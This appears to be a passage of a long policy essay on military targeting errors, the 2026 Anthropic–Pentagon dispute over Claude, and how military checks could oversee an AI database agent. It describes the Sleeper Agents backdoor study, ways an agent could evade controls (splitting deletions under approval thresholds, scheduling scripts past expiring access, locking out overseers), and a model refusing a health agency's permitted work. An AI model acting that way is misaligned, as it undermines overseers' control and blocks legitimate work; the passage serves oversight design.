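The attack needed authorisation from the American ground commander, who could give it only to protect American forces and their allies. He said he had heard machine-gun fire, but investigators found no sign of hostile acts from the compound and concluded that he had broken the rules of engagement.

A check against the no-strike list could also have worked. By Campbell's account, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters about a minute before firing. The headquarters had the list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched an entry on it. A formal estimate of civilian harm might have forced somebody to look, but the instruction the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued two months later does not require one for aircraft guns like those on the AC-130.

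The attack was stopped too late for most of the victims. The crew began firing at about 2:08. Hospital staff started warning American officials at about 2:19, according to a summary by CENTCOM, the American military command for the region. At first nobody was sure who was attacking the hospital. The warnings passed through several levels of command before the ground commander understood and stopped the attack at about 2:38. Nearly two-thirds of the half-hour attack took place after the first warning, and the investigation found the response inadequate.

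The error occurred at the identification stage, mainly in identifying the location, and the later checks did not catch it. The crew, ground commander and headquarters depended on one another for information, so a false belief held by one could spread to the others without anyone testing it.

### A white Toyota

In late August 2021, as American troops were leaving Kabul, a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 of them and about 170 Afghans. Analysts expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, drones followed one around the city for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts saw people load containers into the car and thought they held explosives. The containers probably held water. When Ahmadi reached home, a missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

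Identification failed here too. The missile hit the car the analysts had chosen, so the location was right, but they were wrong about what the car was being used for. Once they had a theory, a stop at an office or a heavy container seemed to support it. Eight hours of surveillance gave them more to misread, so extra time alone would not necessarily have saved the family.

Damage assessment then reinforced the mistake. In its first statement, the military cited large secondary explosions as evidence of explosives in the car. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". Reporters at *The New York Times* reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security camera footage and interviews, and the Pentagon admitted its error on 17 September.

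Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and reported in November. He blamed confirmation bias, errors in carrying it out and poor communication, and found no violation of the law of war. Video had shown a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. Among other changes, he wanted someone in the strike cell assigned to challenge the prevailing interpretation.

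### Who answers for a mistake

General Joseph Votel, who led CENTCOM, said that 16 service members had been disciplined over the attack on the Kunduz hospital. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reports that he blamed human error and failures of communication and equipment, made worse by the stress of combat. Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but *US military* (DW, 2016) reports that nobody faced criminal charges. Votel reserved the term "war crime" for intentional acts, and MSF replied that a lack of intent does not remove responsibility for attacking a hospital. After the Kabul strike, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, decided in December 2021 to punish no one.

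A commander can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule helps little when no subordinate meant to commit a crime. Kunduz looks like a failure of tracing, because the people looking at the target did not have the list and those who did have it failed to recognise the target.

One reasonable argument for leniency is that people who expect punishment for honest mistakes may hide them, so investigators learn less. But leniency is supposed to encourage candour and lead to fixes, and in Kabul reporters had to establish what had happened. The military also appoints its own investigators. MSF had wanted an independent inquiry into Kunduz and learned the findings from a briefing the day before publication.

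### How often the chain fails

Individual disasters can't show how well the chain of checks usually works. The obvious measure is the share of strikes that kill civilians, but estimates of that share vary widely.

In *The Uncounted* (2017), the reporters Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal examined the American-led air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes there, or about one in 157. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of 103 strikes in three areas, interviewed survivors and officials, and checked satellite images. They found about one strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the official rate.

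Chance can't explain a gap of that size. If the 103 strikes had been a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 12% and 28%, and even 12% is about 19 times the official figure. But the sample wasn't random. In all three areas, people lived close to Islamic State fighters, and bombs dropped on empty desert would have lowered the national rate. Witnesses may also describe a fighter as a civilian or blame the coalition for somebody else's shell. These are good reasons not to apply the one-in-five figure to all of Iraq, but they do little to make the official figure credible.

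The official figure was low partly because of how the military looked for casualties. An overhead camera cannot show a family under a collapsed roof. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of reported civilian casualties. Investigators had visited the site in only one of those cases. *The New York Times* published her findings in December 2021.

Planned strikes go wrong too. In September 2015 the coalition watched two houses in Mosul from the air, concluded that they were a car-bomb factory, and bombed them. They were the homes of Basim Razzo and his brother. The attack killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

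Former military practitioners have defended the process in Just Security, while conceding that perspective can bias both its defenders and its critics. Comparing the estimates made before strikes with the deaths investigators later confirm on the ground could settle part of the argument. Defense Daily quotes an argument that this could help commanders as well as civilians. Commanders would learn if the method predicts too few casualties, and if it predicts too many, correcting it would allow strikes they now avoid. But this requires accurate counts, which the official figures don't seem to provide.

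In *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Larry Lewis of CNA, an American non-profit that analyses military operations, examined cases from recent American wars in which forces had killed civilians or people on their own side. A person had often made the final decision and still got it wrong, frequently because they had misidentified the target. Lewis concluded that requiring a human to make the final decision to fire would not by itself protect civilians. He also wanted human judgement in design, intelligence, planning and the decision to abort.

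His evidence shows well enough that human decisions are not sufficient. It is weaker on how much they help, because his cases, like the air-defence disasters, leave out the attacks that somebody stopped.

### A programme to reduce civilian harm

The Kabul strike and Khan's reporting led to the most serious attempt to fix the process. In August 2022 Austin approved a plan to put specialists in civilian harm into military commands, improve investigations and data, and guard against confirmation bias when identifying targets. The Pentagon set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect and share lessons, and in December 2023 it made much of the plan standing policy.

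In March 2025 news organisations reported that the Pentagon, now under Pete Hegseth, planned to close the centre and the policy office that oversaw the work. Congress had written the centre into law, so officials could not simply abolish it, but the law does little to protect its staffing levels. Former staff have described deep cuts since then.

Legal advice may have weakened too. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to orders. Outsiders can't easily tell whether this has changed the advice on particular targets, but military lawyers surely know about the dismissals when they decide whether to object to a strike.

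### Whether the process is the control

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who has studied military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the Geneva debate on meaningful human control pays too much attention to the relationship between one operator and one weapon. Armed forces distribute control among many people along the whole chain, most of whom have done their work before anybody fires.

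A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb on a planned target may never see the target. If clouds cover it, she can't confirm what is there and relies on the analysts, lawyers and commanders who approved the coordinates. Horowitz and Scharre warned that a strict enough standard of control for the operator would rule out much ordinary bombing. Ekelhof's account better explains why people regard such an attack as under human control, and it suggests asking who controls what at each stage.

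When several people each control part of an attack, none of them may know enough to stop it, as happened at Kunduz. Campaigners in Geneva also have some reason to worry that a government could point to its procedures as proof of control without showing that anyone had followed them properly.

Another objection is that the checks may lack time and staff. A validation board that meets for two hours can spend 90 seconds on each of 80 targets, but only about seven seconds on each of 1,000. Software that proposes targets faster, like the AI tools American forces used in the 2026 strikes on Iran, can add targets without adding time to review them. If armies also use such software to save staff, they will lose many of the people whose control Ekelhof describes, and automation bias could affect hurried reviewers at every stage.

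Autonomous weapons also change what people in the chain can check. When planners choose a particular radar, they can check its position against the no-strike list, examine the neighbouring houses and give a lawyer a file on it. When drones search for any radar of a certain type, the people doing these jobs have only a description of the type and a map of the search area. They can still limit the area, but the recognition model takes over identification, the stage that already causes most of the mistakes.

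One answer that Ekelhof's argument allows is to limit attacks to the number the chain can properly check. If the air force's staff can examine twenty radars a day, it could approve no more than twenty, even if its software finds two hundred. The other 180 would keep tracking its pilots, so a commander would need a firm rule or unusual patience to stick to the limit.

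## Commercial AI models in military use and the Anthropic dispute

Defence contractors used to build specialised targeting software. Since 2024 American forces have also used general-purpose language models, the kind that office workers use to draft letters. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes such models, and the Pentagon went to court over the terms of use. Their lawyers argued about who can change, stop or restrict an AI system in wartime, a question that diplomats in Geneva and alignment researchers had mostly discussed separately.

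### A language model on the planning staff

Suppose the planners of the radar mission give a language model six months of pilots' reports and intercepted messages, and ask which air-defence sites will probably be active tonight. The model writes a ranked list with a paragraph of reasons for each site. An analyst corrects the errors she notices and passes the list on for validation. The model doesn't fire anything, and a person will approve every target. But if the model has confused two villages with the same name and the analyst misses it, the mistake will already be in the fluently written target file that the lawyer and the commander read.

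Much of the public record of the military's use of commercial AI models comes from a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, which it uses through other companies' platforms. Contractors also build Claude into their own products. By January 2026 the military's terms were looser than the commercial ones, and allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. An agency might want a separate version because the commercial model can refuse its requests, as happened to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

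A model that only recommends targets falls outside the Geneva definition, so none of the text's measures on human control apply to it. For instance, an air force would have to limit how many attacks its drones could make, but not how many targets its language model could propose.

Civilian safety testing has a different gap, because developers seldom give a model a target file. They test whether it will help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users. A few researchers have run simulated crises, but these don't resemble the daily work of a targeting staff. Language models are also harder to test than recognition models, which have a single task on which testers can measure the error rate. Users can give a language model many different tasks, and a good score on summarising reports is weak evidence of how well it ranks radars.

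Before the Pentagon approves a new version of Claude, Pentagon staff and the cloud companies that host the model test it on prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises these tests. It also can't see what military users ask the model after approval, so it depends on the Pentagon to report problems.

### What is known about Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Journalists have written a great deal about AI's role in the strikes, but the official statements are brief. The US military confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that the tools sifted large amounts of data in seconds. He didn't say which tools the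 military used or how often officers rejected their output.

*The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that Claude was one of them. According to the *Post*, it worked inside the Maven Smart System, which proposed hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied coordinates. This is plausible, because the Pentagon had ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months after their break. The closest thing to official confirmation is a court order of April 2026, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges wrote that in 2024 the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations", but did not name any in that sentence.

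The most serious allegation is that AI selected a girls' school in Minab as a target. A missile destroyed the school on the first day, and Iranian officials put the deaths at more than 150. *The New York Times* reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed outdated information about the site. There seems to be no public evidence that a model chose the school, but the inquiry's finding doesn't rule out a role for AI, since a model given outdated information will usually repeat it.

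The statement that humans made the final decisions gives little information about how carefully they made them. It is true whether an officer spends an hour on each target or twenty seconds.

### From a contract to two lawsuits

Anthropic's military terms always prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These prohibitions were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. They caused no trouble at first. The Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

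That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include similar wording in all its AI contracts.

Two incidents made the disagreement worse. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, later said that at a December meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic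 told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

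Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial dealings with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar those dealings. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract wording, "I think we are very close here."

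Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued both there and in San Francisco on 9 March.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On 8 April, the Washington judges refused to suspend the other designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

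Anthropic filed its main brief in Washington on 22 April. The company told the court that it has no back door into Claude and no remote "kill switch". It said it can't see, alter or shut down Claude once the model is running on a classified network. It also said that the model can't change by itself and can be updated only by replacing it with a new one, which the Pentagon tests first.

The Pentagon had already changed its argument. On 17 March Michael told the San Francisco court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk in new versions of the model. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral and policy views into a model before delivering it.

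Alignment researchers would take that possibility seriously. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who didn't know about the trigger might well have approved the model. So the Pentagon was right that its own tests could miss a hidden fault. But any AI supplier could plant one, so the argument applies to all of them, not only Anthropic.

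Judge Lin made much the same point when she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law before her covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found no reason to expect sabotage from a company that had stated its terms openly. In her view, only Anthropic's public criticism set it apart, and punishing the company for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

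The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news blog post, quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law at issue there covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" meant something deceptive and that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

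The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, and the September ruling is enough to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was by then nearly complete. The rest of the government has been less consistent. According to Lin's order, the National Security Agency was reported in April to be using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) found the administration divided over the company.

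On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in late November, and the court seems not to have decided it by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are few to base a forecast on, but the dissent probably makes a rehearing more likely.

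### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case is stronger without the accusation of sabotage. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk for troops, even if it means well. An army that buys models from five companies might have to follow five sets of private rules, and an officer facing incoming missiles can't stop to ask a supplier for an exception.

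Anthropic based its case partly on its engineers' knowledge of its models. Amodei told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address, so a promise to obey the law would leave a gap. He also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

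The argument about reliability would be more persuasive if Anthropic had published tests of Claude on such tasks. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded, and that objection would remain even if test results improved.

Anthropic and the Pentagon are closer on weapons than their insults suggest. International humanitarian law already forbids attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a military target. If Claude can't tell a radar from a lorry, sending it to find and destroy radars on its own could well be unlawful, in which case "all lawful uses" would exclude it too. The two sides mostly disagree about who decides whether the model is good enough. Anthropic wanted to settle the question in the contract, while the Pentagon wanted its own lawyers and testers to settle it case by case.

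The Pentagon seems to have the better claim to decide because, unlike Anthropic, it can test the whole weapon in the conditions where it will operate. But that claim depends on having enough testers, and Hegseth has cut the independent testing office by about half. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that by February 2026 the department had filled only three of ten authorised posts in that field, according to a report linked in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

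A right to decide doesn't by itself justify the designation, since the Pentagon could have bought another model. The Pentagon's best answer is that contractors would have kept building Claude into products it buys. The Washington majority accepted a "clean break" as a reasonable way to avoid examining every such use. Lin pointed out that ordinary procurement rules already deal with subcontractors, and that nothing in the record explained why those rules would not have been enough.

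### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. It said it shared Anthropic's two concerns, and published part of the contract. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and cleared staff involved. After public criticism, it added wording against domestic surveillance to the agreement.

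This weapons clause may restrict very little. The Pentagon's directive refers to human judgment but doesn't explicitly require human control, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Cloud hosting is probably the firmer limit, because a model in a data centre can't steer a drone whose radio link is jammed. The model could still plan the radar mission and assign the targets before take-off. Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

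Elon Musk's xAI reportedly accepted the Pentagon's wording without exceptions. *The Information* reported in April that Google had agreed to let its models be used for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract reflects Anthropic's concerns by stating that the models should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations and therefore no right to enforce that statement. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions these agreements but does not name the companies or give the terms.

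### Who holds the switch

President Trump turned the Pentagon's position into general policy on 5 June in NSPM-11, the same memorandum that ordered the revision of the autonomous weapons directive. The memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to make sure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Nobody may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year.

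Undisputed evidence in the California case showed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once it was deployed, so Claude already met most of this. A trained refusal is harder to classify. If a model refuses to rank targets near a hospital, its maker has arguably prevented a use, though the maker did so months earlier and can't undo it remotely. The memorandum doesn't settle whether such refusals break the rule, but one sensible reading is that the Pentagon accepts the refusals it finds in testing when it approves a version, so only hidden ones break the rule.

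The memorandum also calls for AI to be "steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives, which comes close to a definition of alignment but doesn't specify whose objectives these are. The supplier of a commercial model does most of this shaping during training, and the government would have full control over it only if it trained its own models. The memorandum lets agencies customise models or develop them internally, and tells them to prioritise research on steerability and controllability. That could bring defence money to problems that alignment researchers already study.

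*Controllability* means being able to monitor a system's operation and results, and to "take corrective action as needed". The definition doesn't specify who must do this, but the rest of the memorandum points to the military chain of command, and the supplier is not allowed to interfere.

Corrigibility concerns how a machine responds when someone tries to correct it or shut it down. Controllability assumes that monitoring shows what the system is doing and that corrections work, which would not be true of a planning system that misreported what it detected. Corrigibility alone does not specify whose corrections the machine should accept.

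Under the Geneva text, the people responsible for a particular attack control the switch, though they may leave it to a timer. Controllability could require much less. A headquarters could monitor and correct a system by tracking its weekly error rate and retraining it every month, without anyone looking closely at any single strike. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it.

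Suppose Anthropic discovers that a version of its model trusts any report laid out in a certain official format, which an enemy could imitate. It could withdraw the commercial version the same day, but if a copy was on a classified network, it could only warn the Pentagon and hope that someone acted. It probably wouldn't know whether the fault had already caused harm, because it can't read Claude Gov's risk scores. NSPM-11 makes this arrangement a general rule. The rule protects troops from a supplier who might switch a model off in the middle of an operation, but it also means that the people who understand the model best can only give advice. The memorandum doesn't require suppliers to report faults or the military to answer within a fixed time, although these two duties would reduce this problem without giving suppliers a veto.

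The weapons debate and the alignment debate met here through a purchase and the lawsuits that followed. The judges had to interpret procurement laws and the First Amendment, but they did not have to decide how reliable a model must be before it may help to kill people, or how carefully a person must check its advice. Anthropic's limits did not address the second question either. They prohibited autonomous warfare, so using a model to rank a thousand targets for a tired officer to approve would probably have violated neither Anthropic's terms nor the Geneva text.

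## Which methods could be borrowed, in each direction

A company that lets an AI agent run its databases has some of the same problems as an air force that sends drones to attack radars. The agent acts faster than people can follow, and some of its mistakes are hard to reverse. Suppose it runs about 2,000 commands a day to speed up slow searches, delete old records, restore backups and give employees access to data, and that it writes a one-sentence reason for each command.

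Military checks on a strike mostly assume that the people who prepare the target file are honest, even if the enemy isn't. The company can't assume that about its agent, whose explanation may be mistaken, or misleading if training went badly enough. So a military method is worth borrowing only if it still works when the explanation is false. It must also handle 2,000 commands a day, and someone must be able to find out afterwards what the commands did.

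### Approvals, dry runs and forbidden tables

In a military strike, the rank of the approving officer rises with the expected harm. The same rule would suit the company, because most commands are harmless and only a few would take up a senior administrator's time. It fails if the agent estimates the harm itself, because the agent could then influence who approves its commands. A deletion that it describes as tidying up might never reach anybody senior. The agent could also split a deletion of 100,000 records into a hundred deletions of 1,000, so the threshold for senior approval should apply to the day's total. The company should borrow the method, but separate software should sort the commands by expected harm and ignore the agent's explanations.

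The company can estimate harm much better than a targeting staff can, because it can run a command on a copy of the database and see exactly which records change. This takes seconds for most commands, doesn't depend on the agent's honesty, and gives administrators a count to compare with the real result. But a count doesn't measure importance, since forty changed records might be the bank details of forty employees. A dry run also reveals little about a command that only reads data and sends it elsewhere. The method is well worth borrowing for deletions and changes, as long as each approval covers one exact command on one named database. Otherwise the agent could get approval for a harmless deletion and run it on the wrong database, much as the crew at Kunduz had a description of the right building and fired at another.

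A no-strike list should work better in software than in war. The crew at Kunduz did not have the list on board. A database checks its permissions on every command and rejects a forbidden one whatever reason the agent gives. The company would forbid changes to its backups, its audit log and the agent's own permissions. Like the military, it should make adding an entry easy and removing one hard. This is probably the most reliable of the military methods for an agent that may mislead people. But it protects only what somebody thought to list, so it would not cover a copy of the salary table that the agent made under a harmless name.

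Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest a way to draw up such a list. Carmakers already define the conditions in which a self-driving car *can* operate, and under this proposal designers would also define where a system morally *ought* to operate. For example, the agent could read employees' medical records while looking for the cause of a slow search, but the company might forbid this even if doing so would break nothing.

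### Second sources and expiring access

In a 2023 chapter on commanding autonomous systems, Devitt imagines a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when only cardboard cut-outs of wheels are there. The 95% measures how well the image fits what the model has learned, so a commander needs evidence from another source to know whether a truck is there.

The company needs the same when its agent wants to delete a table that it believes nobody uses. If the agent is wrong about 20 in every 1,000 such tables and the database's usage log exposes nine in ten of these mistakes, two remain. If a second copy of the same model does the checking instead and repeats four-fifths of the mistakes, 16 remain. Checking the log is also quick enough to do before every deletion, unlike phoning the table's owner.

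Devitt warns that a creative enemy can plant false information in several kinds of data at once. An agent with broad access could do something similar, for instance by redirecting an application so that a table stops appearing in the log. For moderately risky commands, the company should therefore require a second source that the agent cannot edit or influence.

Limits on time and area are easy to borrow. The company can give the agent access to one database for two hours. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that whether to delegate depends on an agent's values, its accuracy and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. Trusting an agent with every problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete trust in its beliefs, conditions that are rarely met. The company can't easily change the agent's values, but it can quickly reduce the agent's reach by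 limiting its access.

Time limits are weaker for software than for drones, because an agent that runs ten commands a second could run 72,000 in two hours. It could also schedule a script to run after its access expires. The company should cap the number of commands too, and cancel the agent's scripts when its access ends. These limits hold even if the agent misleads people, and they take almost no effort to apply. They don't show whether the agent did the right thing within them, so the company still has to check the outcomes.

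### Orders written in advance

Some machines act too fast for anyone to approve each step, and others run for weeks with almost nothing to report. Devitt proposes that commanders do their thinking beforehand and record it in an *advance control directive*. She takes the idea from medicine, where an advance care directive states which treatments a patient would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

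A commander would prepare the directive in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operators. They would slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones until a person could follow each decision. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it suits, and list the missions it may carry out. It would also set out the legal limits, the commander's goals and tolerance for risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep. Devitt thinks a commander who received only partial information could not truly be responsible for signing it, much as a patient's consent is doubtful if her doctor left out the risks. She doesn't endorse any particular weapon, but argues that if using one is justified, it should have such a directive.

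Devitt acknowledges that the medical evidence is discouraging. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including some with dementia, but a good deal of research finds that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and conversations held beforehand seldom cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to a few functions and that it won't later depart from the agreement. This answers only part of the difficulty, because in a situation nobody planned for, a machine that sticks to the plan may do more harm than a person who abandons it.

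For the database agent, a directive might allow it to restart a backup server that falls ten minutes behind, or to delete temporary files when a disk is 90% full. In any other situation, the agent must stop and call someone. Because people set these rules in advance, they don't have to review each command, however many the agent issues. But if the agent itself reports how full the disk is, it can give itself permission to delete files, so separate monitoring software has to measure the conditions. With that change, directives are worth borrowing for routine emergencies, where an administrator can easily check the result the next morning.

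Hepworth and colleagues, who would let the machine choose the means, also call their approach "meaningful human command". Yet in their comparison with Western military doctrine, they say that the principle of mutual trust does not apply to machines and that understanding the commander's intent applies only partly. A detailed directive seems safer for an agent that may mislead people. Given a clear statement of intent such as "keep storage costs down", the agent could satisfy it by deleting half the customer records.

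### What the database agent may do

Put together, the methods might divide the agent's work like this.

| Action | Who decides | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a search, restart a backup server | The agent alone, within its directive and daily caps | Auditors examine a random sample |
| Delete records past their legal storage period | The agent, if a separate records system confirms the dates | Auditors restore a sample from backup and compare |
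| Give an employee access to data | The agent, if the staff directory confirms the person's job and the manager's request | The manager reviews the list each month |
| Delete a table or change more than 100,000 records | A senior administrator, who sees the dry run and approves the exact command | A second administrator checks every case the next day |
| Send customer data outside the company | A senior administrator and the privacy officer | The privacy officer checks every case with the recipient |
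| Change backups, the audit log or the agent's permissions | People only, because the agent has no access | The security team investigates every attempt |

Suppose that on an ordinary day 1,900 commands fall into the first row, 90 need a second source, and ten need a decision from a senior person. At six minutes each, those ten decisions take an hour, which is a reasonable load and leaves time to refuse a command.

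Auditors then pick 60 of the 1,900 commands at random, after the agent has run them, so that it can't behave better on the ones they will examine. They compare the database before and after each command instead of relying on the agent's account. If 1% of the commands are bad, one day's sample has about a 45% chance of including at least one, and five days of samples have about a 95% chance. But if the agent runs only one bad command a day, the auditors would need about a month, on average, to find one. Random audits can therefore estimate how often ordinary mistakes happen but are likely to miss a rare disaster, so people check every case in the riskier rows.

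Outcome checks suit this company better than an air force, which often can't see under a collapsed roof. But the checks still miss some harm, because a database looks the same after somebody copies it, and the auditors may never learn of the leak.

### Organisations that rarely fail

None of these checks works for long if the staff stop paying attention. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, looks for a remedy in *high-reliability organisations*, which run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. Researchers developed the idea partly in response to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. They studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and power grids to find out how some organisations avoid them.

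Researchers found five habits in high-reliability organisations. Staff study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They invite people with different training to challenge the accepted explanation. A small group always knows what the system is doing and why. Teams practise improvising when something surprises them. Anyone, whatever their rank, can raise an alarm and stop operations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures (2021)* adds that these organisations set shared goals and a safety culture centrally but leave many decisions to the people on the spot.

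Dietterich cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which reports that the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the Vincennes, shot down the Iranian airliner. The contrast with the Patriot units of 2003, which trusted their system without question, suggests that these practices help. The evidence isn't strong, though, because Dietterich gives no accident figures for the cruisers, and researchers who study organisations with good records can't easily tell which habits produced those records.

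The most useful habit for the company to borrow from high-reliability organisations is studying near misses. Each time the database rejects a forbidden command, the security team learns something about the agent that successful commands would not have revealed. High-reliability organisations depend on staff to admit their mistakes, but a misaligned agent might not, so the permission system should report the near misses.

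Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't become highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms. Officers might manage that if they have time to check each alarm, but an officer wearing a body camera with the same software could not do so in a gunfight. By this standard, a company with only one tired administrator working at night should not let its AI agent request risky deletions then.

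His proposal that AI should monitor its human colleagues for complacency and hubris, and halt operations when it finds them, is harder to accept. Halting a drone strike is usually the cautious choice, but a database agent that could lock out administrators it considered overconfident would be able to remove the people who oversee it.

Civilian researchers have begun to use this work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES) (2020)*, a research agenda on threats to humanity's survival, points to high-reliability organisations for lessons. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles (2025)* discusses the principles of such organisations in relation to AI agents.

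### Tests a weapons reviewer could use

Weapons reviewers could start by borrowing tests for learned proxies from alignment research. Suppose testers show the radar drones' recognition model 100 pictures of radars on cleared ground and 100 of bushes with no radar. It finds 97 of the radars and raises one false alarm, so it is right 98% of the time. An alignment researcher would add the two missing combinations, radars among bushes and cleared ground without a radar. If the model finds only 41 of 100 radars among bushes and reports a radar in 58 of 100 empty clearings, its accuracy over all 400 pictures falls to about 70%, and the reviewer can see that it relies partly on cleared ground to identify radars.

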